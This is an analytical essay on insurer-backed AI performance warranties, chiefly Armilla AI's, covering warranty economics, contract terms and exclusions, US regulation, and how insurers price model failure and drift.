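# Product warranties as a model for insurer-backed AI performance guarantees: the case of Armilla AI

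## What AI guarantees borrow from product warranties

A product warranty is a seller's promise to repair, replace or refund a product that does not perform as stated. An AI performance warranty applies the idea to software that makes predictions or writes text. The seller names a figure, such as 95% accuracy, and the buyer receives money if the product misses that figure in use. Armilla AI, a Toronto company, tests AI products and sells warranties of this kind, with insurers funding the payouts. Economists have studied ordinary warranties since at least the 1970s, usually for products like cars and refrigerators, and much of what they learned also applies to AI.

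### The buyer's problem

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads patient charts and assigns billing codes. The vendor tests it on twenty charts, and it codes them all correctly. A model with 95% accuracy would do this about 36% of the time, and a model with 90% accuracy about 12% of the time. A perfect result therefore favours the better model by only about three to one, and even that assumes the charts weren't chosen to be easy. A model for loan decisions is harder still for a bank to judge, because a bad loan may take years to show.

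*Warranties* (Wehrt, 1998), an encyclopedia survey, separates properties that a buyer can inspect before purchase from "experience" properties, which the buyer discovers only through use. An AI model's accuracy on a hospital's own records is an experience property, the kind that warranties are meant to cover. Without warranties or a similar device, good and bad products sell for the same price, and sellers of bad products have a strong incentive not to disclose their quality. Economists call this the lemons problem, and *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) starts from it.

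AI buyers often protect themselves with a long trial. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German reinsurer Munich Re (a reinsurer insures insurers), describes vendors stuck in long pilot projects with each new client. In Insurtech Insights' *Armilla AI Raises US$4.5 Million Seed Funding Round to Mitigate AI Risks*, Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says that when a vendor's product breaks down, "it's the enterprise that takes the hit". Both companies sell products meant to address these problems, so they have an interest in emphasizing them, but the arithmetic of the twenty charts does not depend on what either company says.

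### A promise that costs a bad seller more

Any vendor can print "95% accurate" in a brochure, but a promise to pay when the figure proves false costs more for a vendor whose product often misses it. Buyers can therefore infer something about quality from the promise. Michael Spence built a model on this idea in 1977 in which, as Grossman summarises it, many sellers compete and the better ones offer larger warranties.

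Wehrt sets out a version with two sellers, illustrated here with invented figures. A careful vendor spends $100,000 per customer and misses the promised accuracy in 5% of contracts, while a careless vendor spends $90,000 and misses it in 25%. Each miss costs the customer $100,000. Competition pushes each vendor's price down to its costs plus its expected warranty payments.

| Payment if the product misses | Careful vendor's price | Careless vendor's price |
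|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| $50,000 | $102,500 | $102,500 |
| $100,000 | $105,000 | $115,000 |

Without a warranty, the careless vendor charges less, and the buyer cannot see why. Full cover makes the careful vendor cheaper. Their prices are equal when the warranty pays $50,000, so a token refund would not help the buyer tell them apart here. To do that, the payment multiplied by the gap in failure rates has to exceed what the careless vendor saves by cutting corners.

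Grossman reaches a similar result without rival sellers. His model arguably suits AI better, because the buyer faces a single seller of a new product and has no track record to go on. He begins with the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it and is not allowed to lie. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

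A product's quality is often too costly to describe or check, but a breakdown is easy to see, so a warranty against breakdown can replace a description of quality. Under a full warranty, the buyer is equally well off whether or not the product fails, and doesn't need to know the failure rate. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, the buyer can infer that the seller expects to gain at the buyer's expense.

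The customers in this example reason very well. Wehrt, following Spence, also considers buyers who underestimate failure rates. Suppose the customers believe both rates are a third of their true size. The careless product without a warranty then appears to cost about $98,000, which is its $90,000 price plus some $8,000 in expected losses. That is less than the $105,000 price of the careful product with full cover, but the careless product's real expected cost is $115,000. Golding, in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, objects that signalling models like Spence's assume that every buyer with a valid claim makes it.

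The evidence from ordinary goods is also discouraging. *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties* (Tan, 1988) cites four empirical studies that found only a weak link between warranty cover and product quality, and not always a positive one. None of the studies covered AI. Companies with procurement departments may read warranties more carefully than consumers do, though this is a guess.

### Who bears the loss and who takes care

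A warranty is also a small insurance policy. The hospital buys one coding system, which either works or fails. A manufacturer with thousands of customers pays out on a fairly steady fraction of its sales and can build the cost into the price. Wehrt shows that the best warranty covers the whole loss if buyers are averse to risk, sellers are indifferent to it, and neither can affect the failure rate.

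Product warranties usually expire early and exclude a lot. George Priest proposed his "investment theory" in 1981 to explain why. In the extract reprinted as *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (1982), he treats the warranty as a contract that divides the work of maintaining a product and insuring against its failure between maker and consumer. Each task goes to whoever can do it more cheaply. A refrigerator warranty excludes dislodged shelves, for example, because the owner can put a shelf back for less than it costs to send someone to do it.

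Whitford (1982), in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, accepts that such considerations shape warranties but denies that they fully explain them. Priest had examined 62 warranties from 1974 and thought his theory fitted them better than rival theories did. Two-thirds of the warranties made the customer pay to ship a defective product to a service centre. Priest argued that customers who live close by would rather pay their own shipping than buy cover for it. Whitford replied that the clause also discourages people from claiming at all, and that few of them notice it before they buy. Exclusions in an AI warranty could also be explained in either way.

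Priest's rule gives a rough division of labour for the hospital. The vendor chooses the training data, tests the model and ships the updates. The hospital decides which charts go in and whether a clerk checks the output. But as Wehrt points out, many failures depend on both parties. His example is a car engine, which needs a competent manufacturer and a sensible driver.

A warranty creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose a failure costs $100,000 and the warranty pays $60,000 of it. The vendor will then spend on prevention as if a failure cost $60,000, and the hospital as if it cost $40,000. A larger payment makes the vendor more careful and the hospital less so. No single payment gives both the right incentive, because each would have to bear the full $100,000.

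*Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) uses this conflict to explain why warranties only partly insure buyers. *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) extends the account to warranties that shrink with time and end long before the product wears out. Tan infers that where the user's care matters more than the maker's quality, products with generous warranties can fail more often than those with limited ones, which may explain some of the weak correlations in the data.

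### Why a young vendor needs an insurer

The discussion so far has assumed that the seller can pay. Wehrt notes that a warranty loses its credibility if the firm dissolves before the defects appear. A start-up with eight customers may be in that position, because it has too few contracts for its payouts to average out and one bad year could bankrupt it. Worse, a vendor that thinks it may close within two years has little reason to limit what it promises. An insurer with a large balance sheet solves this problem because it can pay claims even if the vendor has closed.

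It may also weaken the guarantee as a signal of quality, which worked only because careless vendors paid more to honor their own promises. Grossman observed that people can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold them the burglar alarm. He thought it important that the seller provide the coverage, so that terms differ from seller to seller. An outside insurer would work just as well if it knew each seller's quality and charged accordingly, but he thought this was rare.

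If an insurer cannot tell the two vendors apart, it might charge each $15,000 for full cover, the average of their expected claims. The careless vendor could then sell at $105,000 and the careful one only at $115,000, so the warranty would subsidize the worse product. Careful vendors would stop buying cover, leaving the insurer with careless ones whose premiums are $10,000 below their expected claims. Insurers call this adverse selection, where those with the worst risks are the keenest to buy. If the insurer instead charges the careful vendor $5,000 and the careless one $25,000, the careful vendor can again sell at the lower price.

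A buyer can learn about as much from an insurer-backed guarantee as the insurer knows about the product. This is why Armilla tests a model before offering a warranty, and why so much depends on those tests. Insurance also creates moral hazard, since a vendor that has passed the loss on to an insurer has less reason to maintain the model, unless it bears part of the loss or expects to pay a higher premium at renewal.

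Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, offers its AI Productivity Guarantee without an insurer. *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026) announced the guarantee on 4 June 2026. An AI agent reviews each finished Devin session and decides whether the work was useful; code the customer never merged does not count. The agent then estimates how long a human engineer would have needed. Cognition converts the hours into dollars at a standard rate and, near the end of the annual contract, compares the total with what the customer consumed. It makes up any shortfall with credits, up to $10 million.

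Because Cognition bears the cost of the guarantee itself, it keeps an incentive to perform that insurance would weaken. But the credits are worth something only while Cognition survives and the customer still wants Devin, and Cognition uses its own estimator to determine whether it owes any. Wu says the company checked the estimator against time estimates from customers' engineers, which offers some reassurance, though Cognition ran that check too. A vendor with eight customers could hardly offer the same guarantee credibly.

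### Armilla and the companies around it

In an Armilla warranty, the vendor makes the promise in its contract with the buyer. Armilla assesses the model and underwrites the risk, deciding whether to accept it and on what terms. Insurers fund the remedy, and reinsurers supply capital behind the warranty. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* describes the case of MKIII, a vendor whose model helps banks and credit unions decide on loans. MKIII's warranty pays compensation if the model's accuracy drops below thresholds that Armilla has verified.

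Armilla began in 2020 and, by its own account, spent its first years evaluating AI systems for accuracy, robustness and fairness. In 2023 it joined Lloyd's Lab, the ten-week accelerator of the London insurance market. According to *Armilla AI*, a profile published by Lloyd's, the company designed both the warranty and a liability policy during that programme. It launched the warranty, called Armilla Guaranteed, on 28 September 2023 with Chaucer, a specialty insurer and reinsurer, and the reinsurers Swiss Re and Greenlight Re as partners (Armilla, 2023).

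In 2024 Armilla became a "coverholder", a firm that can issue policies on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters. On 30 April 2025 it announced AI liability insurance, which covers claims by third parties harmed by an AI system's errors (Armilla, 2025). In January 2026 it raised the limit on that cover to US$25 million per insured.

Armilla now describes liability as its only focus, but it still sells the warranty. The listed backers vary by source. The page with the MKIII case includes Swiss Re, while Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* names only Chaucer and Greenlight Re. Those two have also invested in Armilla, so they stand to lose if it misjudges a model and to gain if it sells more warranties. These two incentives may conflict.

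The idea predates Armilla. Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model, and it too insures the guarantees that vendors give their customers.

### How a model differs from a machine

A warranty can cover a refrigerator that stops cooling, but an AI model makes some errors even in normal service. Munich Re tells prospective clients that no model can ever be perfect, however good its data and staff, and Ramakrishnan said much the same at the launch in 2023. BUDDI AI, an early Armilla client, guarantees hospitals that it will code more than 70% of their charts automatically each month at 95% accuracy. If accuracy here means whole charts, a hospital that processes 10,000 a month could find mistakes in 350 of the 7,000 automated ones, and BUDDI AI would still have met its guarantee. An AI guarantee therefore has to be based on a rate, and the parties have to agree beforehand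 on how to measure it.

Wehrt distinguishes manufacturing flaws, which affect a fraction of units, from design flaws, which affect every unit, and notes that economists have written mainly about manufacturing flaws. A seller who knows of a design flaw will not offer a warranty, so a warranty on such a product is offered only by mistake. Software has almost no manufacturing flaws. Every hospital using the same version of a model has the same blind spots, though how often they cause errors depends on the hospital's own charts. A company that sells 1,000 refrigerators with a 5% failure rate can plan for about 50 claims, but a vendor with 1,000 customers on one model may go for years without a claim and then receive hundreds in a month.

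## What the warranty promises and when it pays

One80 Intermediaries' *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), both from June of that year, describe Armilla's terms in the most detail. One80, an American wholesale broker that places cover for other brokers' clients, offered the warranty in partnership with Armilla. The term sheet is only a sample, and One80 reserved the right to change it, so a contract signed today may differ.

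### From assessment to payment

Armilla assesses a model before issuing a warranty. It assessed Accend's system, which rates the risk of doing business with a given company. According to Armilla's *Accend’s Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024), the assessment tested how accurately the system scored risk and sorted companies by industry, and whether it still worked when inputs were altered or incomplete. Repeated runs produced slightly different classifications. Armilla also reviewed Accend's data governance and security.

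The results go into a verification report. Together, the report and Appendix A of the contract specify the model's intended use and known limitations, the metrics, and the payout schedule. Armilla then warrants to the buyer that the vendor's service will perform in line with those metrics, which can cover accuracy, fairness or a business result. Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that cuts escalations by 20%.

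BUDDI AI guarantees both 95% accuracy and automatic coding of more than 70% of charts. If it guaranteed accuracy alone, it could meet the guarantee by coding only the easiest charts and leaving the rest to the hospital's staff.

A buyer who finds a shortfall must first notify the vendor, which then has an agreed period to repair the model. If the repair fails, the buyer files a claim with Armilla. One80 Intermediaries lists what the claim must contain:

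- the dates of the shortfall and of the repair period
- the data needed to reproduce the results
- the results the buyer expected
- access to the version of the model in use

Armilla checks the claim and pays the buyer directly, within "a reasonable period".

Some of this evidence may be hard to produce. The vendor usually hosts the model and has probably changed it by the end of the repair period, so the version that failed may no longer exist unless someone kept a copy. The fault is also harder to reproduce in software that, like Accend's, can give different answers to the same question. A particular error may not recur, although the error rate over a thousand records should stay about the same.

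### A $400,000 claim

Suppose a hospital pays $400,000 a year for billing software with a 95% accuracy threshold. Under the term sheet, the warranty lasts one year, has no deductible and pays at most the model's annual cost, which here is $400,000.

In May a clerk checks 1,000 automated charts and finds 90 wrong, an accuracy of 91%. (If the clerk had checked 200 and found 12 wrong, the hospital would have a weak case, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% gets at least 12 of 200 wrong about 30% of the time.) The hospital notifies the vendor, which has 60 days in this example to fix the problem. The vendor tries, but accuracy is still 91% in a new check, and the hospital files its claim.

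One80 Intermediaries calls the payout "parametric", meaning it depends on the measured performance, not on what the buyer lost. As an invented example, suppose Appendix A sets a payout of $100,000 for each percentage point below 95%, up to the limit. The software codes 50,000 charts a year, and each wrong chart costs the hospital $300 in staff time and lost income.

| Accuracy over the year | Cost of all errors | Warranty payment | Cost left with the hospital |
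|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $750,000 | None | $750,000 |
| 93% | $1,050,000 | $200,000 | $850,000 |
| 91% | $1,350,000 | $400,000 | $950,000 |
| 85% | $2,250,000 | $400,000 | $1,850,000 |

The hospital accepted the first $750,000 of losses when it agreed to 95%, so the threshold works rather like a deductible, even though the contract has none. At 91%, the hospital loses a further $600,000 and recovers $400,000 of it. At 85%, it loses a further $1.5 million but still recovers only $400,000. It would recover less under a less generous schedule, because the annual fee is only the maximum payment.

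Armilla owes nothing beyond the scheduled payment. The hospital cannot claim separately for overtime, penalties for overbilling, bills that health insurers reject, or the cost of moving to another vendor. These consequential losses could easily exceed the subscription fee.

Armilla also caps its payments at $1 million per contract and $3 million per model, however many customers use the model. A buyer with a $1.5 million subscription therefore could not recover all of it. Eight hospitals with $400,000 subscriptions would have $3.2 million of cover in total. Because the same flaws in the model would affect all of them, they may well all claim in the same year, and the $3 million cap would then leave them $200,000 short. The guide gives no rule for dividing the money among them.

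### What the exclusions remove

Several exclusions assign a task to whoever can do it more cheaply, as Priest's theory of warranties predicts. The warranty does not cover use outside the purpose stated in the verification report, or faults in processing steps that are not part of the vendor's service. If the hospital's scanner drops pages, the hospital is the one that can fix it. The warranty also excludes outages of the system that hosts the model, but software contracts often promise uptime separately.

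The exclusion for changes to the model is harder to defend on these grounds, because the buyer doesn't control the vendor's updates. The warranty does not apply if the vendor modifies the model and its performance departs from the verification report. Read literally, the exclusion could bar a claim after a failed repair, since a repair is a modification, though Appendix A may deal with this.

Dawson (2026), writing in Armilla's newsletter *Covering AI*, reports that large buyers' contracts now commonly forbid vendors from updating an AI system without the customer's written approval. This helps only if the customer can tell a good update from a bad one, and a hospital that could do that would have less need of a warranty.

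The warranty also excludes cyber-attacks and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). The buyer's cyber insurance may not pay for these either. One80 Intermediaries warns that traditional cyber policies do not fully address data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, or prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that the model reads. Armilla now gives the example of a bank's AI assistant whose warranty supports its resistance to "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its rules. This example is hard to reconcile with the 2024 exclusion, so Armilla has probably changed the wording for at least some clients.

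The most important exclusion concerns data. A main reason for wanting cover is that no test before purchase can rule out drift, a fall in performance because the data or the world has changed since the test. The 2024 form excludes use of the model with "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading data relative to the training and test data". Read narrowly, this excludes only defective records, such as charts with blank fields, but it could also be read to exclude any data that differ from what Armilla tested.

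Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward. The new charts are complete and accurate, but the test data contained few like them, and the AI's accuracy drops. This loss is covered under the narrow reading but not the broad one. Even under the narrow reading, Armilla could argue that children's charts fall outside the use described in its report.

A model can also drift while its inputs look the same. After a rise in unemployment, borrowers with the same incomes and credit histories may default more often. The data exclusion does not seem to apply to this case, but other exclusions may apply to similar ones. The form excludes faults caused by government or regulatory action, which could include a change in official billing rules. Its list of force majeure events (disasters outside anyone's control) includes disease, so a pandemic that changes the mix of patients could void the cover too.

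Under the 2024 wording, the warranty protects a buyer fairly well against a model that was never as good as its test suggested, but much less well against one that got worse because the world changed. Armilla reported that when BUDDI AI's chief executive, Ram Swaminathan, welcomed the warranty in 2023, he listed bad clinical data and differences in reimbursement guidelines among the risks that made it necessary. The 2024 exclusions would remove much of the cover for bad data and perhaps some of the cover for differences in guidelines. Insurers can choose to cover drift. Munich Re, for example, lists data drift and shifts in borrower behaviour among the causes of loss it insures for MKIII, the vendor of the loan model.

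Another clause appears to limit the promise to Armilla's own testing. According to the guide, Armilla is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy of the AI Verification Services". Under a literal reading, Armilla could owe nothing if a model scored 95% in a competent test but fell to 85% in use, because the test was accurate when Armilla ran it.

But the same form promises that the vendor's service "will perform" to the agreed metrics, and the claims procedure includes a request for the version of the model in use. Neither would make much sense if only the original test counted. American courts often read ambiguous insurance wording against the company that drafted it, which would favour the buyer here. Still, a buyer would do better to have the clause rewritten than to rely on a court.

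### Who makes the promise

In the 2024 form, Armilla makes its promise directly to the buyer, who is the named insured, files the claim and receives the money. In Armilla's more recent descriptions, the vendor makes the promise in its own contract, and an insurer funds what the vendor owes.

MKIII is an example of the newer arrangement. Its model predicts loan defaults from more than 4,000 facts about each borrower. When it announced the partnership, Armilla (2025) said the warranty compensates for "verified losses" if accuracy falls below the agreed thresholds. That compensation could be worth far more than a subscription refund, because a lender can lose more on a handful of bad loans than it pays for the software.

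Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes this warranty as "insured through Armilla's CLIP". It does not expand the abbreviation, but in the insurance trade CLIP stands for contractual liability insurance policy. IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, defines this as coverage for a company's contractual obligations. Car dealerships that sell service contracts are typical customers. The definition fits MKIII, which owes its customers money under a guarantee and wants an insurer to reimburse it.

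Vendors need a separate policy for this because their existing insurance often won't pay. Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) explains that technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers a technology company's professional mistakes, has a standard exclusion for liabilities the company took on by contract. Many performance guarantees fall under this exclusion.

If the vendor goes bankrupt, the buyer is in a weaker position under a contractual liability policy than under the 2024 form. Under the 2024 form, the buyer can still claim from Armilla, although it may struggle to get access to the model. A contractual liability policy belongs to the vendor, so the buyer needs some right to be paid by the insurer if the vendor cannot pay. For service contracts, the New York State Senate's *Required disclosures; service contract reimbursement insurance policy* requires the policy to state that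 the insurer will pay or perform if the provider fails to. An AI guarantee may not count as a service contract, so a buyer would be wise to ask for the same clause in writing.

Armilla and Munich Re both claim to insure MKIII's model. Munich Re's *Case Study*, published in August 2025, describes a policy that covers MKIII's losses from inaccurate predictions. Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?* reports that Munich Re covers the model's errors directly, while Armilla evaluated the software and helped obtain cover from reinsurers including Greenlight Re. Neither company's announcement explains how the two would share a loss.

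The payout depends on how many borrowers default, but MKIII's co-founder, Bryan Adler, said the main value of the insurance was "capital relief", meaning that lenders can hold less capital against their loans. Lenders benefit from this even if the insurance never pays, as long as the insurers could pay if they had to.

In April 2025 Armilla named Swiss Re, Chaucer and Greenlight Re as backers of the warranty. Only some of its web pages on the warranty list Swiss Re, and Armilla's *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI*, which describes all its products, omits it. Chaucer and Greenlight Re appear in all the lists, so they are probably current backers. Swiss Re may have withdrawn, but only the policy itself would show whether it has.

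### When US law treats a guarantee as insurance

Each American state regulates insurance, and a company needs a licence to sell it. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025), by two lawyers at Holland & Knight, found little precedent on whether an AI guarantee counts as insurance. A contract can meet the technical definition of insurance and still escape regulation if the insurance is only incidental to another business. Courts in several states consider the contract's "principal object and purpose". These courts and the regulators also consider how much control the company has over the risk it takes on.

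Under these tests, a vendor that refunds its fee when its own model misses a target probably isn't selling insurance, since its business is selling software and it controls the model. This is less certain for a vendor that promises to cover a lender's bad loans, because defaults also depend on the economy. Armilla's promise in the 2024 form looks more like insurance than either. It covers another company's product and carries a separate premium, and the term sheet has headings such as "Named Insured" and "Policy Period". The odd clause in which Armilla warrants only its own verification work may be an attempt to tie the promise to something it controls, though this is a guess.

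Selarnick and Hoffnagle advise companies that want their guarantee to count as a warranty to keep limits close to the product's price and exclude events beyond their control. They say companies should include the cost of the guarantee in the product's price instead of charging a separate fee, and should avoid marketing it as a major new offering. They also recommend stating whether retraining the model resets the cover, which would resolve some of the doubt about updates.

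This legal advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the economic purpose of a guarantee. Buyers can infer something about quality from a warranty only if they notice it and the payout is large enough to deter a careless vendor from offering it. A vendor that follows the advice will offer a smaller, less visible warranty.

A contractual liability policy avoids part of the problem because the insurer's side of the arrangement is openly insurance, but the vendor's promise to its customer still has to pass the state's tests. Armilla offers its insurance products through surplus lines insurers, which the buyer's state generally does not license or supervise. Buyers can get such cover only through specially licensed brokers.

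### What liability insurance adds

Armilla's AI liability insurance covers settlements and legal defence costs when a third party makes a claim. If the hospital holds the policy and its software overcharges patients, the policy could cover their lawsuit, but it would not pay for the hospital's own overtime. If the vendor holds the policy, the hospital is the third party. It could sue the vendor for losses the warranty didn't cover, and the vendor's insurer might pay. But software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, in which case the hospital would recover little more than before.

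The liability policy is also more explicit about drift, which Armilla (2026) lists among the causes of third-party loss that the policy covers. Another is hallucination, when a model presents false information as fact. In one of Armilla's examples, a lender's model misclassifies applicants after its input data shifts, and the policy covers a partner bank's claim for its losses. The 2024 warranty might have excluded the same shift. The liability policy also covers harms that no accuracy threshold would capture, including defamation, leaks of confidential information, property damage and investigations under AI laws.

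Armilla currently offers up to $5 million per model, within an overall limit of $25 million per insured. That is well above the $1 million that the 2024 warranty could pay on a contract, but Dawson reports that large customers often require their AI vendors to carry cover of more than 10 million per claim. A vendor that depends on a single model could get at most half of that from Armilla.

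## How an insurer prices a model without a claims history

Insurers usually price a policy from past claims on similar policies. A new AI model has no such record, so Armilla relies on tests of the model. In Thaler's *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, Ramakrishnan said the company has "a ton of data" from deploying and testing AI systems. He said it shows how likely a model is to fail in a given use and what the failure might cost. He was promoting Armilla's liability policy, but the company also evaluates a model before issuing a warranty. Tests are a better guide to how often a model errs today than to how often it will err in ten months.

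### The price on the term sheet

An insurance premium has to cover three costs:

premium = expected payout + charge for uncertainty and capital + expenses and profit

The expected payout is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. The price also covers the money an insurer must keep ready for a bad year and the possibility that it has misjudged the chance of a claim. Armilla does not publish how it calculates these amounts. The 2024 sample terms from One80 Intermediaries give only the resulting price of 3% to 5% of the model's subscription, plus an assessment fee of $10,000 to $20,000.

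For a hospital with a $400,000 subscription, the premium would be $12,000 to $20,000 a year. The assessment fee applies once per model, however many customers buy it, so the warranty suits products that are expensive or widely sold. For a model with one customer paying $50,000 a year, the premium would be at most $2,500, and the assessment would cost at least four times as much.

Suppose 60% of the premium goes to paying claims. That leaves 1.8% to 3% of the subscription for payouts. If every failure led to a full refund, the insurers would break even when 1.8% to 3% of contracts failed each year.

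To see what this implies about accuracy, suppose the hospital checks 1,000 randomly chosen charts once a year and gets its $400,000 back if more than 50 are wrong. The approximate figures are:

| True accuracy | Chance of a shortfall | Expected payout | Premium if 60% pays claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.02% | $100 | $160 |
| 96% | 5% | $20,000 | $33,000 |
| 95% | 46% | $185,000 | $308,000 |
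| 94% | 90% | $360,000 | $600,000 |

If a model's accuracy drifts from 97% to 96%, the required premium rises by a factor of about 200. If accuracy falls to 95%, the premium reaches three-quarters of the subscription fee. The price on the term sheet is about right for a model with a true accuracy of 96.2%. A vendor that wants to promise 95% therefore needs a true accuracy more than a percentage point higher, and most of the insurers' risk is that drift will eliminate that margin.

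A more gradual payout schedule makes the price less sensitive. If the warranty paid $100,000 for each percentage point below 95%, prorated for fractions of a point, the expected payout at a true accuracy of 95% would fall from $185,000 to about $27,000. The vendor's right to repair the model before a claim should reduce the expected payout further.

Armilla also has to estimate the model's true accuracy from a limited test. Suppose the model scores 96.5% on 1,000 charts. If that figure were exact, the chance of a shortfall in the hospital's later check would be about 0.6%. But the score could be a point too high by luck. Allowing for this raises the chance to between 4% and 5%, assuming Armilla knows nothing else about the model. Testing on 10,000 charts would bring it back below 1%, but someone has to establish the right answer for each chart. Even at $3 a chart, this would cost $30,000,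 more than the entire assessment fee. Armilla could use answers that the vendor or hospital already holds, but it would then have to trust them.

### What Munich Re examines

Munich Re has published more about its method. It first reviews how the vendor builds and maintains the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor update procedures. It then uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. According to Munich Re, the premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is.

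Jascha Prosiegel, who leads the company's underwriting of AI risks in North America, gave more detail in *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for an actuarial seminar. For the second step, the slides list stress tests and variation in performance over time and across subsets of the data. A model that scores 96% every month would presumably cost less to insure than one that averages 96% but swings between 93% and 99%. Prosiegel also compares a model to a portfolio of insurance policies. Each prediction carries a small chance of error, as each policy carries a small chance of a claim. Munich Re insures only the errors above the expected number.

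The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024) describes a similar pricing method. The insurer compares past or test performance with the threshold to estimate the chance of a shortfall, then works out what a shortfall would cost. In the article's example, a fraud detector has a 10% error rate in testing but 20% in one month of real use, so its user faces twice the expected fraud claims. The method is harder to apply to generative AI because people may disagree about whether an answer is wrong, and the developer of the underlying model may update it during the policy.

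Munich Re now also offers this cover through Mosaic, a specialist insurer (Mixides, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, 27 February 2026). The policies cover up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, far more than the $1 million that Armilla's 2024 warranty could pay on a contract. Mosaic sells and underwrites them, and Munich Re's aiSure unit supplies the technical expertise. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, says his team focuses more on the model and how clients use its outputs than on the client's industry (Coverager, *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*).

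In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Bertram says the threshold differs for each risk. For example, a vendor might promise that a property valuation model will come within 10% of the sale price, or that a fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic requires historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. A new model might still qualify if its vendor can run it on old cases, such as loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on. But those records omit applicants the lender rejected, and a new model may approve some of them.

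### Estimating failure when the inputs change

Prosiegel distinguishes two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as with the hospital's new children's ward. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as with borrowers after a rise in unemployment.

*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating a model's chance of failure that can allow for covariate shift. Four of its six authors worked at Munich Re. The method applies to models that predict a number, such as the remaining health of an electric car's battery. Munich Re insures a guarantee on such predictions for TWAICE, a German software company. Carrier Management reports that if TWAICE's estimate of a battery's health is off by more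 than 2%, its customers receive eight times what they paid for the battery.

The method builds on conformal prediction, a technique that puts a range around each of a model's predictions. The user chooses a probability, say 90%, and the technique uses the model's errors on cases outside its training data to find a range wide enough to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. For an insurer, the contract already fixes the range at plus or minus 2%, and the probability is unknown. Singh and colleagues therefore look for the widest conformal range that fits inside the contract's range. The true value must fall inside the contract's range at least as often as inside this narrower one, so on average the estimated chance of failure is not too low.

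The simplest calculation is based on a count of the model's errors. Suppose engineers measure 999 batteries by hand and find that 39 of the model's estimates were off by more than 2%. The method counts the next, unseen battery as a miss too, which gives a failure rate of (39 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 4%. With a payment of eight times the price, the expected payout would be 32% of what the customer paid. A failure rate of 0.5% would reduce the expected payout to 4%.

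This counting works if future batteries resemble the measured ones. Under covariate shift, the method gives more weight to measured cases that have become more common. Suppose a billing model codes 97% of adults' charts correctly but only 80% of children's, and children's charts make up 2% of the test data. Its overall accuracy is about 96.7%. If the new ward raises the share of children's charts to 20%, accuracy falls to 93.6%. The insurer could predict this drop from the new mix of charts before anyone had checked their codes. But the reweighted estimate depends heavily on the children's charts, and a test of 1,000 charts would contain only 20 of them, so the 80% figure could easily be off by ten points.

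Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments, which used simulated data with two input variables. Without drift, their risk estimates were slightly too high on average for all four model types tested, as intended. Under a strong simulated covariate shift, the unweighted estimates understated the risk. The weighted estimates stayed on the high side on average but varied widely from one trial to the next. The experiments also assumed that the exact change in the mix of inputs was known, whereas an insurer would have to estimate it.

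The mathematical guarantee does not extend to concept drift. It also holds only on average over many sets of test data, so the estimate for a particular client can still be too low. Singh and colleagues leave abrupt changes in markets and customer behaviour to future work, although these are among the changes a lender would most want to insure against.

Later work from Munich Re and its partners covers models that sort cases into categories, as billing software does. In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) compared several risk-assessment methods on five sets of images. No method was best on all five. Isotonic regression, a common technique, was often accurate but tended to understate the risk, which is the more expensive mistake for an insurer. The conformal method usually overstated the risk, sometimes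 by a lot when there were many categories, but the researchers could not prove that it always would. They also left drift to future work.

### Pricing the worst years

An insurer also has to hold capital for years much worse than the average. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, include this cost in their formula. They model liability insurance, so their results do not carry over directly to refunds. In the current version of the paper, the premium is

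(1 + μ) × E + r × (T − E)

where E is the expected payout and T is the average payout in the worst 5% of cases. The term μ covers administration and profit, and r is the yearly cost of holding capital. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki set μ at 15% and r at 6%. In their main example, this produces premiums 20% to 24% above expected payouts, close to the margins in American malpractice insurance. More than 80% of the premium would then go to claims. A small new product like Armilla's probably has higher costs per contract, which is why the earlier calculation assumed 60%.

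Their main example is software that reads mammograms. It gives each scan a score, and the clinic follows up every patient above a cutoff. In the screening scenario, only 0.8% of women have cancer, so software that flagged nobody would be 99.2% accurate. With the most accurate cutoff, the software flags almost nobody and finds about 1% of cancers. With the cutoff that minimises losses in the worst cases, it finds 67% of cancers but flags about 16% of all women, nearly all of them healthy.

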